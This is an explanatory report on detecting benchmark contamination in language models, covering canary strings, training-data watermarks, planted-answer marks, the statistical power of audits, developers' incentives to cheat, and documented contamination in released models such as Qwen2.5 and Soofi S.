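A benchmark's author can plant a mark in the questions before publishing them and keep secret some of the information needed to detect it. This makes it harder for developers to try out the contamination test in advance. If the author chooses the mark at random, they can also calculate how often an uncontaminated model would show it by chance.

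### Canary strings

The simplest mark is a canary string, a single unique code placed in every file of the benchmark. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. Developers were supposed to search their training data for the code and drop every document that contained it. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench code in their own canary strings, so that a developer who filters for BIG-bench removes them too.

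The code can also serve as a test. A model can't guess a long random string, so if it recites the string without web access, it almost certainly trained on text containing that string. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reproduced the BIG-bench string.

A model's recitation of the canary string is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because people also put the string in blog posts about evaluations. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the recitation that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmarks. But Google filters by searching for the text of benchmark questions, not for the canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says this removes the questions whether or not the string is there. If so, a model could learn the string from blog posts without seeing the questions.

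Near-misses complicate the test further. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, has a 28-character canary and counts approximate matches as well as exact ones, using

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length

A model that reproduces the 28-character canary string with one wrong character scores 96%. However, the first 22 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", so a model that guesses those correctly scores 79% even if it gets the last six wrong. The threshold has to be well above 79%.

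A model's failure to recite the canary string is hardly evidence that it wasn't trained on the benchmark. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a model's chance of memorising a planted secret depends on how easily it can work the secret out from the surrounding text. A cheating developer can also delete the string and keep the questions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries don't work against a developer who wants the benchmark in the training data.

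### Watermarks in the wording

A mark is harder to delete if it runs through the wording of every question. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reword each question and a program to steer the model's word choice. Before the model picks each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token.

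Setting δ = 4 makes each green token about 55 (e⁴) times as likely relative to the red ones. If two words fit equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one 98% of the time. If only one word fits, the model usually picks it even if it is red, so the text remains readable. The watermarked version of one science question had 73% green tokens, compared with 47% in a version reworded without the watermark.

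A model trained on the watermarked questions becomes slightly more likely to predict the same green tokens. To detect this, the tester feeds the questions to the model, records its most likely token at each position, and counts how many are green. For a clean model, the expected share is 50%.

The preference is small, but it can be detected over many predictions. After 16 exposures to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 53% of a model's 47,000 predictions were green. That is 13 standard deviations above an even split, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁸. The same share of 1,000 predictions would give a p-value of 0.03.

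Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting three watermarked benchmarks up to 16 times. The table gives the p-values and the accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Exposures | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | p = 0.001, gain 4.3 | p = 0.06, gain 3.1 | p = 0.000002, gain 5.1 |
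| 8 | p = 0.000003, gain 9.5 | p = 0.00003, gain 9.9 | p < 10⁻¹², gain 10.2 |
| 16 | p < 10⁻¹², gain 18.2 | p < 10⁻¹², gain 24.9 | p < 10⁻¹², gain 23.5 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test detects eight of the nine contaminated cases and flags none of the three clean ones. The case it misses has the smallest gain and is on the benchmark with the least text. Three clean cases provide very little evidence about false positives, so the claim of a low false positive rate depends on the calculation.

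That calculation can be wrong. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) retested the method on invented articles with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One of the two keys they used for pretraining tended to give high green counts even on models that had never trained on marked text. The words a clean model prefers can, by chance, fall in the green half more often than the calculation assumes.

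Their remedy is to compute the green count for a million random keys and rank the real one among them:

p = rank of the real key / number of keys

If the real key ranks 50th out of a million, the p-value is 0.00005. Such p-values are accurate on average over many keys, but a benchmark author uses only one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest first checking that the chosen key behaves normally on clean models.

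They also found the watermark harder to detect than the earlier results suggest. In training runs of about 10 billion tokens, the watermark test could not detect a single exposure. It clearly separated marked from unmarked training only after eight or more exposures, and only in models trained from scratch. Loss-based tests were nearly perfect even after one exposure, but they used matched comparison texts or reference models that an outside tester would seldom have.

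### Comparing the public wording with private versions

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use the same watermark differently. The author makes several reworded versions of each question, each with its own key, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. For each question i, the tester computes

dᵢ = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

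A t-test then checks whether the average dᵢ is clearly below zero. If a model has a perplexity of 5.6 on the public version of the duck egg problem and averages 6.0 on the private ones, dᵢ is −0.4. One such difference could be chance, but consistently lower perplexity on the public versions across hundreds of questions is hard to explain unless the model was trained on them.

Comparing public and private versions avoids a problem with comparing original questions to reworded ones. Models tend to prefer machine-written text, and a simple word-counting classifier could tell originals from rewordings with an AUROC of 83% or 84% on three of the four benchmarks. Its AUROC was only 51% to 57% when telling public versions from private ones.

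Rastogi and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with each question appearing once. STAMP detected all four benchmarks, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. Membership tests on single questions performed at chance level. Without the watermark, STAMP's p-values rose to between 0.001 and 0.02, so the different keys make the versions easier to tell apart, but much of the test's power comes from the paired comparison.

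Thirty tests on five models that had not trained on the marked text produced no false positives, and the lowest p-value was 0.12. With so few tests, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 10%. A stricter check used the contaminated model and questions it hadn't trained on, watermarked with the same public key. Again, no p-value fell below 0.05.

In a direct comparison with four exposures, STAMP gave p-values near zero, while Sander and colleagues' test gave 0.61 and 0.13. The comparison used a weaker watermark (δ = 2) than the one in the table above, which puts Sander and colleagues' test at a disadvantage because it counts green tokens. A later method, *Perturb Your Data* (2025), also marks text by paraphrasing it, and could still detect the mark after 5 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

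### Planted answers with random targets

Both watermark tests need grey-box access, but *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mark that a tester can read from a model's answers alone. The benchmark's author adds questions that contain a distinctive phrase and gives them an answer chosen regardless of whether it is correct. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a motor is J, but the planted version ends with "Trust your intuition—select one!" and lists A as the answer.

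The author adds several such phrases, each to many questions, and picks one answer letter at random for each phrase. To test a model, the author finds the model's most common answer to the questions with each phrase, then counts how many of these answers match the letter picked for that phrase.

A single phrase would not be enough, because some models fall back on a favourite letter when they are unsure, and with ten options that letter would match the planted one a tenth of the time. With several independent draws, the author can calculate the chance of a false accusation exactly. Suppose a clean model always answers C. For each phrase, the chance that the author drew C is 1 in 10, as it is for any other letter. The number of matches for a clean model therefore follows a binomial distribution, whichever letters it favours.

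With eight phrases, the chance of at least six matches is:

| Matches | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² | 0.00002268 |
| 7 | 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 | 0.00000072 |
| 8 | 0.1⁸ | 0.00000001 |
| 6 or more | sum | 0.00002341 |

The 28 is the number of ways six of the eight phrases can match. The total is about 1 in 43,000, so an author who tested 1,000 clean models would expect 0.02 false accusations. A single match is not evidence of contamination, because 57% of clean models would have at least one.

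Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the questions with planted ones in MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and in Big-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They then fine-tuned five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each benchmark separately, for a single pass. When the test used eight phrases, the contaminated models matched all eight in nine of the ten cases and seven in the other. No clean model matched more than one. A threshold of seven would have caught every contaminated model, with a false positive rate below one in a million on MMLU-Pro.

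The training also raised Llama 2's score on the genuine MMLU-Pro questions from 16% to 62%, and Qwen2.5's from 61% to 78%. Less intense contamination was harder to detect. When Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard, the number of matches ranged from five to eight, and a threshold of six would have missed one of the five models. On open-ended instructions, where the planted answer was an opening phrase instead of a letter, Llama 2 matched only four of eight. Cheng and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the method at the scale of pretraining.

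### What an adaptive developer could do

Sander and colleagues designed their test mainly for accidental contamination. They acknowledge that a malicious developer could weaken the watermark by rewording the questions, or bypass it by training only on the answers, but they tested neither method.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) provides indirect evidence about rewording. It studied a different watermark, which identifies a model's own output. After a second model reworded the marked text, the test still detected the watermark in 35% of texts from one model and 57% from another. Those figures are for the reworded text itself, and a model trained on such text would probably carry a weaker trace.

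STAMP is probably vulnerable to rewording too. It assumes that training makes a model favour the exact public wording, but a developer's own rewording might resemble the private versions about as much as the public one. Rastogi and colleagues could still detect contamination when the training data contained only 40% of a benchmark's questions, but those questions kept their published wording.

Filtering out marked text is a threat mainly to DyePack, because a developer needs to remove only the planted questions and can train on the rest. In a watermarked benchmark, every question carries the watermark, so filtering would remove them all. Cheng and colleagues didn't test DyePack against filtering and don't claim that it would hold up. They argue that having to find the planted questions would at least make cheating harder.

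Finding and removing the planted examples might not take much effort. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried standard filters on benchmark data containing planted examples of a different design from DyePack's. A filter that looks for unusually high perplexity caught at most 3% of them at a false positive rate of up to 5%. But the planted examples tended to have unusually low perplexity, so a filter that looks for low perplexity would have an AUROC of 90% or more on two of the three datasets, though only 59% on the third, MMLU. DyePack's recurring phrases and wrong answers might be easier or harder to find.

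Secrecy still gives the benchmark's author some advantage, because a developer without the watermark key or STAMP's private versions can't run the test to find out whether an evasion worked. DyePack keeps less secret, since the planted answers are in the public file and only their location is hidden. A developer who finds the phrases can check a model for matches before releasing it.

The marks can survive some later training. Sander and colleagues finished inserting the benchmarks three quarters of the way through training, and the watermark was still detectable at the end. None of the three teams tested their marks after reinforcement learning, which can hide contamination from loss-based tests.

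### The cost to the benchmark

All these marks have to be in place before release. Benchmark authors can publish a marked edition of an existing benchmark, but developers can still train on the unmarked one.

Watermarking also changes the questions. Rastogi and colleagues found that five models kept the same ranking on the watermarked benchmarks, although some scores moved by about three points. For example, Llama-3-8B rose from 51.8% to 54.9% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B fell from 59% to 56% on MMLU. An older kind of mark, which replaces letters with lookalike characters, had a much larger effect, lowering Llama-3-8B's score on TriviaQA from 68.9% to 44.3%.

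Similar average scores can hide damage to individual questions. Sander and colleagues report that some questions stopped making sense after rewording, especially in maths, and that these failures can be hard to spot. Using a larger model for the rewording fixed some of the failures. But maths and code leave little choice of words, so even a very good model may have few places to put a watermark.

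DyePack leaves the genuine questions unchanged but plants extra questions with wrong answers in the file. If a tenth of the questions are planted and each has ten options, a perfect model graded on the whole file would score about 91%. Anyone who wants an accurate score needs the list of planted questions, but publishing that list would let developers leave those questions out of training.

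## Mathematical limits on detection and the developer's incentives

A contamination test may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test had little chance of detecting contamination. A test's power is its chance of detecting contamination that is present. Shihab and colleagues worked out what limits this power and how many questions a tester needs. Their results also show how a developer can benefit from weakening the signal of contamination, even without removing it completely.

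### What limits the power of an audit

Suppose that a fraction α of a benchmark's questions was in the training data. The tester wants to know whether α is zero. Each question gives a result, such as a loss or a flag, which follows one distribution for unseen questions (P₀) and another for seen ones (P₁). The result for a randomly chosen question follows the mixture

Q = (1 − α) · P₀ + α · P₁

How well the tester can distinguish Q from P₀ depends on α, on the number of questions m, and on how differently the model behaves on seen questions. Shihab and colleagues measure that difference with ρ:

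ρ² = average of (r − 1)² over unseen questions

Here r is how many times likelier a result is for a seen question than for an unseen one. If training left no trace, r is always 1 and ρ is 0, so no number of questions will help. For any test with a false positive rate of at most τ, they prove that

power ≤ τ + ½ · √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

When α · ρ · √m is close to zero, the second term almost vanishes, and the test flags contaminated models hardly more often than clean ones. Halving either the exposed fraction or ρ quadruples the number of questions the tester needs. Statisticians already knew this scaling, and Shihab and colleagues claim as new only its application to contamination audits.

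A real test seldom uses all the available information. Its efficacy, e, is at most ρ, and a tester can estimate it beforehand from questions known to be seen or unseen:

e = |average score of seen questions − average score of unseen ones| / standard deviation of the unseen scores

If the tester compares the benchmark's average score with a known clean average, the number of questions needed is roughly

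m ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) / (α · e))²

The values z₁ and z₂ come from the standard normal distribution. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate, and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power.

### A worked example

In the experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues, Min-K% flagged 36.9% of the questions that a model had trained on verbatim, at a false positive rate of 5%. If 10% of a benchmark leaked this way, the test would flag 8.2% of all its questions instead of 5%. The standard deviation of a single flag on unseen questions is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218, so e is 0.319 / 0.218 = 1.46. The formula gives

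m ≈ (2.93 / (0.1 × 1.46))² ≈ 400

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which is more than enough. But when a model was trained on reworded questions, Min-K% flagged only 5.05% of the seen questions. At that rate, the flagged share of the whole benchmark would rise from 5% to 5.005%, e would be 0.0023, and the tester would need about 160 million questions.

The formula assumes that the number of flags is normally distributed and varies equally for clean and contaminated models. The number varies more for contaminated models, so in the verbatim case 400 questions give about 85% power, and 90% takes about 500. The figure of 160 million questions has a bigger weakness, because the 5.05% rate of flagging seen questions has a margin of error of 1.3 points. If the true rate were 6.35%, about 220,000 questions would be enough. If it were below 5%, no number of questions would be enough, because the test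 would flag seen questions less often than unseen ones.

If the 5.05% figure is accurate, the theorem gives a firmer limit. If 10% of the 1,319 questions leaked in reworded form, no method of combining the flags could have more than 5.4% power. Even if every question had leaked, the limit would be 9.2%.

These limits apply only to the Min-K% flags, and another test might do better. The test that compares a model's loss with that of a reference model flagged 7.5% of reworded questions. At that rate, a tester would need about 66,000 questions to detect contamination if 10% of the benchmark had leaked, but only 2,600 if half had, and 660 if all had. Pooling the results might expose a developer who trained on a whole benchmark in reworded form, provided the tester had a good reference model and knew how often the test flags clean questions of the same kind.

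### Why "nothing found" needs a statement of power

Shihab and colleagues calculated the smallest exposed fraction that a test would detect 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Efficacy | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

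With an efficacy of 0.25 and 500 questions, a negative result does not rule out a leak of 40% of the benchmark. A tester should therefore report how large a leak the test would probably have caught. For Min-K% on GSM8K, the formula gives at least a 90% chance of detecting a verbatim leak of about 5.5% or more of the benchmark.

That statement would be true but misleading, because it covers only verbatim leaks. An adaptive developer chooses the form of the contamination, and the tester has to guess that form when estimating e. If the tester assumes verbatim copies but the copies are reworded, the test has about 5% power when the tester believes it has 90%.

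Shihab and colleagues measured how much the form of contamination matters by training Pythia-160M, a very small model, on four copies each of questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD. They compared the model's loss on these questions with its loss on held-out ones, then subtracted the same gap for a model that had continued training without them. Over five runs, the average difference was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with shuffled words and −0.01 for answers alone.

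Paraphrasing hid much less of the contamination here than in the experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues. One likely reason is that Pythia was trained on the whole text instead of mainly on the answers. The paraphrase result is also less reliable than the result for exact copies, because the test raised too many false alarms in two of the five runs. Training on answers alone left no measurable trace, but whether such training raised the score was not measured in the experiment.

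The sample-size formula was too optimistic for small samples. Shihab and colleagues trained small models on one half of a text collection and used the other half as non-members, which gave them nine well-matched trials. The formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts for 80% power, but the actual power was 1% to 74%. Simulating the test on known texts gave better sample sizes, with 79% to 92% power in eight trials. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommended sample size.

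They also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the exposed fraction. This limit never rose above zero in their trials, and certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would have taken between 3,500 and 79,000 texts in each group.

All these calculations need matched sets of seen and unseen questions, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model. They also assume that contamination doesn't change the model's behaviour on unseen questions. This assumption is doubtful because training on half of a benchmark often raises accuracy on the other half.

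### Why a membership test cannot prove training

Using more questions does not solve the problem of false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can't give convincing evidence that a large commercial model trained on a particular text. Such evidence requires showing that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag a model trained in the same way but without the text. Measuring that rate would require training many such models, which outsiders can't do.

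Testers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running the suspected model on other texts that it certainly didn't train on. Zhang and colleagues use an invented case to show how misleading this can be. Among models that never trained on a certain text, half have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other new text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly accuse half of these models, but its false positive rate measured on the other texts would be zero.

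Finding suitable comparison texts is also hard. Using texts from just before and just after the end of data collection avoids large differences in date, but the developer may have last copied their source much earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.

Another approach compares a published text with drafts that its author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears in reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia.

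This last objection is weaker for benchmarks than for copyright claims, because a model that learned a test question from a forum post is contaminated even if its developer never used the benchmark file. The objection still matters for deciding whether the developer cheated.

An unknown false positive rate is most damaging when the signal is weak. If the comparison questions differed from the benchmark by just the 0.005 percentage points in the worked example, a clean model would look as contaminated as one with a 10% leak of reworded questions.

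Zhang and colleagues describe a design that avoids the problem. Before publishing, the author picks one text at random from N equally likely alternatives. The tester later ranks all the alternatives by the model's loss and accuses the developer only if the published one is among the k lowest. A model that never trained on the published text can't depend on the random choice, so

false positive rate ≤ k / N

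With 1,000 alternatives and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%, whatever else the model trained on. Random canary strings fit this design as long as nobody copies them elsewhere, and watermarks with a random key use the same principle.

The third method they accept is verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt makes a model recite a long, unpredictable passage. They estimate its false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, although nobody can count the continuations exactly.

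These methods protect honest developers from false accusations, but a dishonest developer may still avoid detection by rewording the questions and filtering the model's output. The strongest evidence is therefore easiest to get against developers who did not try to hide contamination.

### When cheating pays

Whether a developer cheats depends on the expected reward as well as the risk. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of open French-English models, describe this choice as a game. Each developer picks a contamination level c between 0 and 1 and receives

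payoff = g · (c − average c of the others) − q · c − L · p(c) − F

The gain from scoring higher than competitors is g, and the damage to the model's general quality is q. L is the penalty if someone detects the contamination, which happens with probability p(c). F is a fixed cost that applies only when c is above zero.

The other developers' average lowers the payoff by the same amount whatever a developer does, so it has no influence on the best choice. If g is no larger than q, nobody cheats, even if detection is impossible. If g is larger, the best positive level c* is where a little more contamination adds as much expected penalty as net gain:

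L · p′(c*) = g − q

Everyone chooses c* if the net gain, (g − q) · c* − L · p(c*), exceeds the fixed cost F. Otherwise nobody cheats. The equation gives the best level only if the risk of detection rises at an increasing rate as c grows. If the risk rises steeply at first and then levels off, the best choice is either no contamination or as much as possible.

For example, let p(c) be c², g = 10, q = 4, L = 10 and F = 0.5. Then c* is 0.3 and the net gain is 0.9, which exceeds the fixed cost of 0.5, so everyone cheats. Because they all cheat equally, nobody gains an advantage, and each gets a payoff of −2.6 instead of the zero they would have had if nobody had cheated. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the net gain to 0.45, which is less than the fixed cost, so nobody cheats.

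Godey and colleagues think that g is probably larger than q currently, because the field values benchmark scores more than the quality of ordinary text. They also believe that no existing method can identify mildly contaminated models with great confidence. Their own decision not to decontaminate their training data fits the model. They made it partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not decontaminated either.

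### The deliberately contaminated Gaperon models

Godey and colleagues studied the effects of heavy contamination by training model versions called Garlic on a mixture that included benchmark test sets. The table compares Garlic's average five-shot scores with those of the Pepper versions, which were trained on some benchmarks' official training questions but not deliberately on the test sets. The set of benchmarks differs between model sizes.

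| Parameters | Pepper | Garlic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| 8 billion | 67.1% | 70.1% |
| 24 billion | 65.9% | 81.1% |

The largest model gained 15 points on average and rose from 52% to 80% on MMLU. That only brought it level with good models of similar size, such as Gemma 3 27B at 82.3%. In a separate experiment with the 8B model, test data had to make up 16% of the final training mixture to match the average score of Qwen2-7B, and further increases brought diminishing gains. Above 75%, the model had only memorised the questions, and its scores collapsed if the prompt's format differed slightly from the training format.

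The loss in quality was modest. Godey and colleagues had a language model rate story continuations written by 8B versions with up to 50% test data. Coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grammar hardly changed. Contamination may explain only part of this decline, because the clean model in the comparison had stopped training 500 billion tokens earlier, and the other data in those later stages could also have lowered the scores.

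Contamination also helped on some benchmarks that were not in the mixture. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8B model's score rose from 39% to 56%, and none of the other three held-out benchmarks showed a clear loss. A tester who compared a high score with the model's score on one of these held-out benchmarks might therefore have found nothing suspicious. If contaminated training provides useful practice, q may be small or negative for developers who care mainly about exam-style tasks.

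### Does more contamination raise the risk of detection?

The game assumes that p(c) always rises with c, from 0 for a clean model to 1 for a model trained only on benchmark data. Training on exact copies fits this assumption. When Dekoninck and colleagues increased the number of copies from one to five, Min-K% flagged about three times as many of the seen questions.

With reworded copies, the same increase raised Llama's accuracy on the seen half from 61.7% to 64.0%, but the flagged share barely changed, from 5.5% to 5.05%. The risk also depends on what happens after contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that later reinforcement learning weakened detection but preserved most of the score gain. A single number c therefore can't determine the risk, because two developers who use the same amount of benchmark data can face very different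 chances of detection.

If evasion makes p(c) flat, the penalty no longer limits how much a developer contaminates, and in the numerical example every developer would choose the maximum. But rewording also reduces the gain, in Llama's case to about a quarter. If g falls from 10 to 2.5 while q stays at 4, developers no longer benefit from cheating at all. Nobody has measured whether reworded data damages quality less than verbatim data, so the example doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice.

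Score-comparison tests detect larger score inflation more easily, so they might restore the link between how much a developer cheats and the risk of being caught. That link fails when the gain carries over to the new questions, as it did for the Garlic model on CareQA.

The game also sets p(0) to zero, so nobody ever accuses a clean developer. Real tests sometimes flag clean models. If an honest developer risks punishment anyway, cheating adds less risk.

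The reward also need not grow steadily with c, although the game assumes it does. *Gaperon* itself found diminishing gains, and on a leaderboard a higher score may matter only if it changes the ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark made up of several datasets as an election, with the datasets as voters and the models as candidates. It calculates the smallest share of datasets that a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. A developer close to the top might need only a few, so it could gain much more from a little contamination than one far behind.

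## Contamination found in released models

Several released models have turned out to be contaminated, but none of the cases below shows a developer trying to evade a contamination test. Most were discovered because the model recited benchmark text, outsiders read the published training data, or the developer admitted the problem.

### Fixes from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark that February.

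The first signs of contamination came from OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a particular new parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out details, and it changed its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

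All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 had part of a task's title as a hint and produced the new line of code from the official fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed. It also quoted the four lines that the fix removed and the comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames.

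These examples vary in strength as evidence of contamination. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix, but the model put the line earlier in the function than the real fix did, and a good programmer could guess much of the line from the title. The Astropy lines were in the project's public code until the fix removed them, so Claude could have learned them without training on a copy of the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, or how often the procedure would flag a model that had never trained on them.

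Remembering a fix is especially useful on this benchmark because many of its tests are flawed. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests accept only a function with a specific name that isn't in the task description. A model that failed all 82 tasks and solved every other one would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for models to improve without remembering fixes.

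OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested using SWE-bench Pro instead. Using the same procedure on that benchmark, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken.

The analysis contains no evidence of evasion. The 12 projects are public, and many developers routinely train on them. A developer who wanted to hide the contamination would presumably have tried to stop the model from reproducing the fixes from memory.

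### Half-finished questions from MATH-500

Comparing scores on old and new questions has also raised suspicions about released models. In 2024, some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the older benchmark that GSM1k imitates, and ConStat found inflated GSM8K scores. Small gaps like these can have other causes, such as a difference in difficulty. It's much harder to explain how an uncontaminated model could complete a long question from only its beginning.

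Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave each model the first 60% of a maths question and checked whether it wrote the rest word for word. The table shows how often each model did.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
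| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's low figures show that the missing text is hard to guess, but a longer opening makes it easier. Given 80% of each MATH-500 question, even Llama completed 17.8% of them, because a short ending is often predictable.

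Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions from only the first 60% of each question's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B was also given the first 40% of a question, which stopped before the number 2²⁴ that the question is about. It supplied the missing text and solved the problem correctly, while Llama invented a different problem.

Both Qwen models scored zero on the 2025 competition and on LiveMathBench, which appeared after their release. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in their training data.

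Wu and colleagues used this finding to explain an earlier result about reinforcement learning. Other researchers had found that it improved Qwen's maths scores even when the rewards were random or wrong, but did little for Llama. Contamination could have been the reason, but so could Qwen's greater ability at maths. To test which it was, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have trained on. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 considerably, but on the new problems only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

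The proposed explanation is clipping, which limits each update in reinforcement learning. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, above any possible probability, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. In a contaminated model, the memorised answers are already likely, so the training can make the model produce them more often without teaching it any maths.

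The experiment is weaker evidence for contamination than the completed questions. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the model earned partial credit for coming close, so they differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A model could also give its correct answers a high probability because it is good at familiar kinds of problems. The untrained model did much better without the chat format, so some of the gain on MATH-500 came from getting used to that format. New competition problems of the same difficulty would have made a fairer comparison.

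The contamination may have been unintentional. Wu and colleagues point out that websites publish benchmark problems with their solutions, and that removing all of them from a huge web crawl is notoriously difficult. The models had also learned the original wording, which a developer trying to evade detection would have had good reason to change.

### Reworded GPQA questions in the data for Soofi S

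Soofi S is an open model with about 32 billion parameters, built by a German research consortium and released in July 2026. Its training data included reworded test questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and from GPQA-Diamond, a subset on which developers often report scores. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed this in a revised version of the model's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

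The questions were in QA-base, a dataset the consortium had published. It was supposed to contain paraphrases of the official training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Shortly after the release, people examining the dataset noticed that it also contained paraphrased GPQA test questions. The consortium checked its records and confirmed this.

Droste and colleagues attribute the contamination to a labelling mistake. GPQA has no training questions, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, lists the whole test set under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test set. The same kind of mistake also let in the benchmarks TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling.

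This explanation is believable. The consortium reported no scores on those other three benchmarks, so it gained nothing by training on them, and it had published the evidence itself. The rewording doesn't suggest an attempt to hide anything, because the consortium paraphrased everything in QA-base, and the report cites similar practices in the training of Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

The developers had noticed nothing unusual during training. The model's GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of that phase's data. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and maths part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that paraphrased questions, when diluted this much, raise a score so slowly that the increase looks like real progress.

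A comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, might have raised questions about Soofi S's GPQA-Diamond score. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally led Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on that benchmark. The two models were almost level on related benchmarks, with Soofi S 1.2 points ahead on ARC-Challenge, 1.1 ahead on the science and maths part of MMLU, and 0.2 behind on MMLU-Pro.

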